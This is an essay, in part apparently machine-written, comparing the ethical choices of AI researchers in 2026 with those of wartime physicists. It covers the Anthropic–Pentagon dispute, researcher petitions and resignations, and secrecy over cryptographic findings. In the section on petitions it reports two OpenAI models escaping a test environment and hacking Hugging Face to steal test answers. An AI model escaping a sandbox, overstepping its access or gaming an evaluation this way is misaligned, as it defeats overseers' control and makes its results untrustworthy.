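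In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, got into a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of them. The company had accepted military work, signing a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), it wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, it designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors doing Pentagon work.

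Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a judge in northern California ruled for the company and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to consider reliance on Claude a national security risk. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering a further appeal.

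The Pentagon's position resembles Harold Urey's view that scientists answer first to their governments. Congress and the courts decide what the military may lawfully do, and on this view a supplier that adds its own conditions puts its private judgment above theirs. Anthropic could reply that the law does not yet adequately cover these uses, and that a seller is normally free to turn down terms it dislikes. James Franck also attached a condition to his war work in 1942, but he asked only for a hearing, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that the customer would have to observe.

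Employees of Anthropic's competitors took its side. *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), a news item of 26 February, reported more than 200 signatures on an open letter whose signers wrote that the Pentagon was trying to get from Google and OpenAI what Anthropic had refused. The number later reached nearly a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The letter directly answered the argument that refusing is pointless because someone else will do the work, since a refusal has more effect if competitors refuse too. Scientists in 1945 had no way to organise a joint refusal across laboratories. But TechRadar also mentioned reports that both companies were negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

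### Petitions and resignations over AI itself

Many AI researchers worry less about military customers than about the technology itself. They mainly fear that AI systems will take over designing their successors, improve faster than anyone can follow, and escape human control. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

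The statement came after two OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list made on the first day, counts 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. Seventy people in Chicago signed Szilard's final petition. The more striking difference is in who signed. The names on the 2026 statement include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. This is rather as if Oppenheimer and Compton had signed with Szilard. It made the statement impossible to ignore, but it also meant that the signers were asking the government for help with a race that some of them were leading.

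Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus that any AI laboratory that stopped alone would put itself at too great a disadvantage. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, warns that an agreement between companies to hold back could currently break competition law. Szilard faced a similar coordination problem in 1939, though no law prevented an agreement then.

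In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Two colleagues publicly agreed with much of this but stayed. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years is above 10 per cent. Coxon prompted Joe Benton, who had worked under Hubinger and left two weeks earlier, to explain his own departure. Benton was joining METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks, because he thought the public would never demand restraint while it could not see what companies were doing.

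Rotblat had to leave Los Alamos without saying why, whereas Coxon's resignation led others to speak within days. Any effect on the work itself is harder to see. Before Coxon resigned, both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done. OpenAI had nevertheless begun training a model on 28 August significantly more powerful than any it had released.

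### Whether safety researchers should leave

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, went further than Coxon. On 8 October he addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio 2026), to the researchers he had trained. He admitted that he had played down AI's dangers for years because he loved the work and needed to believe it was harmless. He thought people at the companies were now making the same mistake. He argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes gave way to releasing the next model.

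He conceded that people inside have far more information and resources than the public does, but he rejected the claim that each company or country must get there first because only it can be trusted. This objection is close to Schummer's test of whether you could want everyone to follow your rule, because if every laboratory reasons that it is the responsible one, they all race.

Bengio has a stake in the answer, since he runs LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is trying to build safer AI, and he ended by appealing for recruits. That does not make him wrong, but he was offering a particular alternative, and safety researchers who think his technical approach will fail have less reason to follow him.

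The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had made a careful case for joining a company eleven months earlier. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, gave several reasons:

- AI companies can do useful things that outsiders cannot, such as setting an example in testing for danger and sharing evidence of it.
- One person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall.
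- Slowing AI down mostly buys time to learn how to make it safe, so some people should work on safety as well as on restraint.

Carlsmith put the probability that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thought that no company had an adequate plan. He saw only one viable justification for trying to build AI far smarter than people, which was that somebody else might do it anyway. He also worried that a salary, shares and like-minded colleagues would change his opinions. He negotiated the right to publish most of his writing without approval, and wrote that he hoped to leave if he decided he had made a mistake.

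The wartime record gives Bengio some support, since the insiders failed to prevent the use of the bomb and Rotblat lost little influence by leaving. But Rotblat was not working on safety, and nobody at Los Alamos could have made a bomb harmless by staying. Finding a reliable way to control AI systems would have no equivalent in the Manhattan Project. The closest parallel is gas mask research, which saved lives and also helped armies go on using gas. Carlsmith's argument therefore depends on whether safety work mainly makes AI less dangerous or mainly makes companies willing to build it faster. Bengio thinks safety work is not slowing the race enough, and Carlsmith thinks the good that Anthropic can do probably outweighs what the company adds to the race, but neither has strong evidence.

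People who stay on a project could at least decide beforehand what would make them leave. Most of the physicists who had joined the atomic bomb project because of Germany had not decided this, and they kept working after Germany surrendered.

### Withholding results in 1940 and 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

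This resembles the voluntary embargo on fission papers in 1940, but the companies have a better reason to expect secrecy to work. The physicists' knowledge would still be dangerous however long they kept it secret. Weak cryptography can be replaced, and the newer standards the government recommends do not share the flaw. The companies intend to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. Once everyone has moved, the secret will matter much less, although anyone who has stored old encrypted messages may still be able to read them.

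Anthropic and OpenAI also had to reveal more than the wartime physicists, who left foreign colleagues to notice the missing papers and guess the reason. The companies announced that the weaknesses exist, which gives others a reason to look for them. Without some announcement, though, few organisations would hurry to replace systems that seemed to work.

The two groups differ in who makes the decisions. In 1940 a committee of scientists judged papers from their own field. In 2026 two companies and a government know the details, and everyone else has to trust their assurance that the public faces no immediate threat. Joliot-Curie saw in 1939 that such arrangements work only if everyone capable of the discovery takes part, and the companies themselves point out that American laboratories are not the only ones capable of it.

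### What people use the comparison for

Campaigners for restraint mostly compare AI with the atomic bomb. Yoshua Bengio told AFP in September that AI needs guardrails like those on nuclear arms (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). A week later he complained to the UN Security Council that companies admit to catastrophic risks but excuse themselves by saying they are in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). In October he and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

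In his open letter Bengio also recalled the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and blamed its failure on an arms race that neither side would leave first. The plan also failed because the American and Soviet governments disagreed about its terms. Anyone who wants a treaty on AI will have to settle similar questions about who checks whom and in what order.

Others use the same history to argue for going faster. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. In November 2025 President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science, and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. Both had the project's speed and success in mind. A national AI project run the same way would probably also copy its secrecy, which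 kept scientists with doubts from finding one another. It might even continue after its original purpose was gone, as the Manhattan Project did after the defeat of Germany, the enemy it was meant to deter.

Gas comes up less often, mainly in arguments about autonomous weapons. In 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on those beyond meaningful human control. They wrote that most chemists have no wish to build chemical weapons and have broadly supported the treaties against them. That is a fair description of recent decades, but the American Chemical Society fought the Geneva Protocol in 1925 and held that position for forty-five years. Chemists came to support a ban after governments had largely stopped relying on gas, so the precedent is less encouraging than the signers suggested.

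### Which lessons apply to AI

Today's AI companies have more in common with the German dye firms of 1914 than with Los Alamos. They employ many of the experts, sell mainly to civilians, and have found that armies also want their products. The Manhattan Project had a single customer that could have ended it with one decision, but nobody can end AI development that way. Governments can still restrict it, as the United States did in 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its two most advanced models for several weeks.

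Refusing weapons work achieves less for AI researchers than it did for Max Born, because AI is general-purpose. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the gap between civilian and military AI unusually small, and warn that researchers often do not know that their work may affect combat. Their examples include Defense Llama, from an American company, and ChatBIT, from researchers linked to the Chinese army, both built on a model, Llama, that Meta had released to the public. Meta's scientists were not doing weapons research, just as Haber was not when he made ammonia. His ammonia process is therefore a better guide for most AI researchers than his poison gas, and they can more usefully ask what conditions to attach to a model before releasing it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, one of whom taught at the US Army War College, want researchers to help write the rules for military AI, because officials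 lack the technical knowledge to do it alone. A pacifist might reply that better rules would also make the weapons easier to accept.

The argument for building a weapon before an enemy does also changes when it is applied to AI. Frisch and Peierls thought a British bomb would deter a German one, which made sense because a bomb does nothing until somebody uses it. Their argument mostly still holds if the main danger is a hostile government with AI that obeys it, but if the main danger is an AI system that its own makers cannot control, building it first protects nobody. People who disagree about racing China often disagree about which danger is more likely.

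The wartime physicists also understood their risks much better than AI researchers do. In 1942 some of them worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations persuaded them that it would not. AI researchers have no comparable calculation. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment and could be far too high or too low. Still, it is hard to imagine Compton approving the first bomb test if a senior physicist had told him it had a one in ten chance of killing everyone.

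AI staff are freer than wartime scientists mainly in what they can say. Civilians such as Born, Meitner and Rasetti could turn down weapons work without much penalty, but none could have published an open letter about a secret programme or asked rival laboratories to refuse with them. The 267 anonymous signatures and Google's dismissals suggest that this freedom has limits, and a national project could remove much of it.

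Two of the older lessons apply with little change. The first is that employers and officials keep a promise only as long as it suits them, as with Google's pledge on weapons and the hearing that Franck was promised. The second is that people in a race need a way to find out what their competitors are doing. The Allied physicists did not know that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb in 1942, and outsiders today cannot see how advanced the companies' unreleased models are. To address this, Benton proposes independent assessment of the companies, with stricter rules on reporting accidents.

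The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that governments will accept inspections of a dual-use industry. But they accepted them more than eighty years after Ypres, when most armies had decided they could manage without gas, and no major government has decided it can manage without AI.
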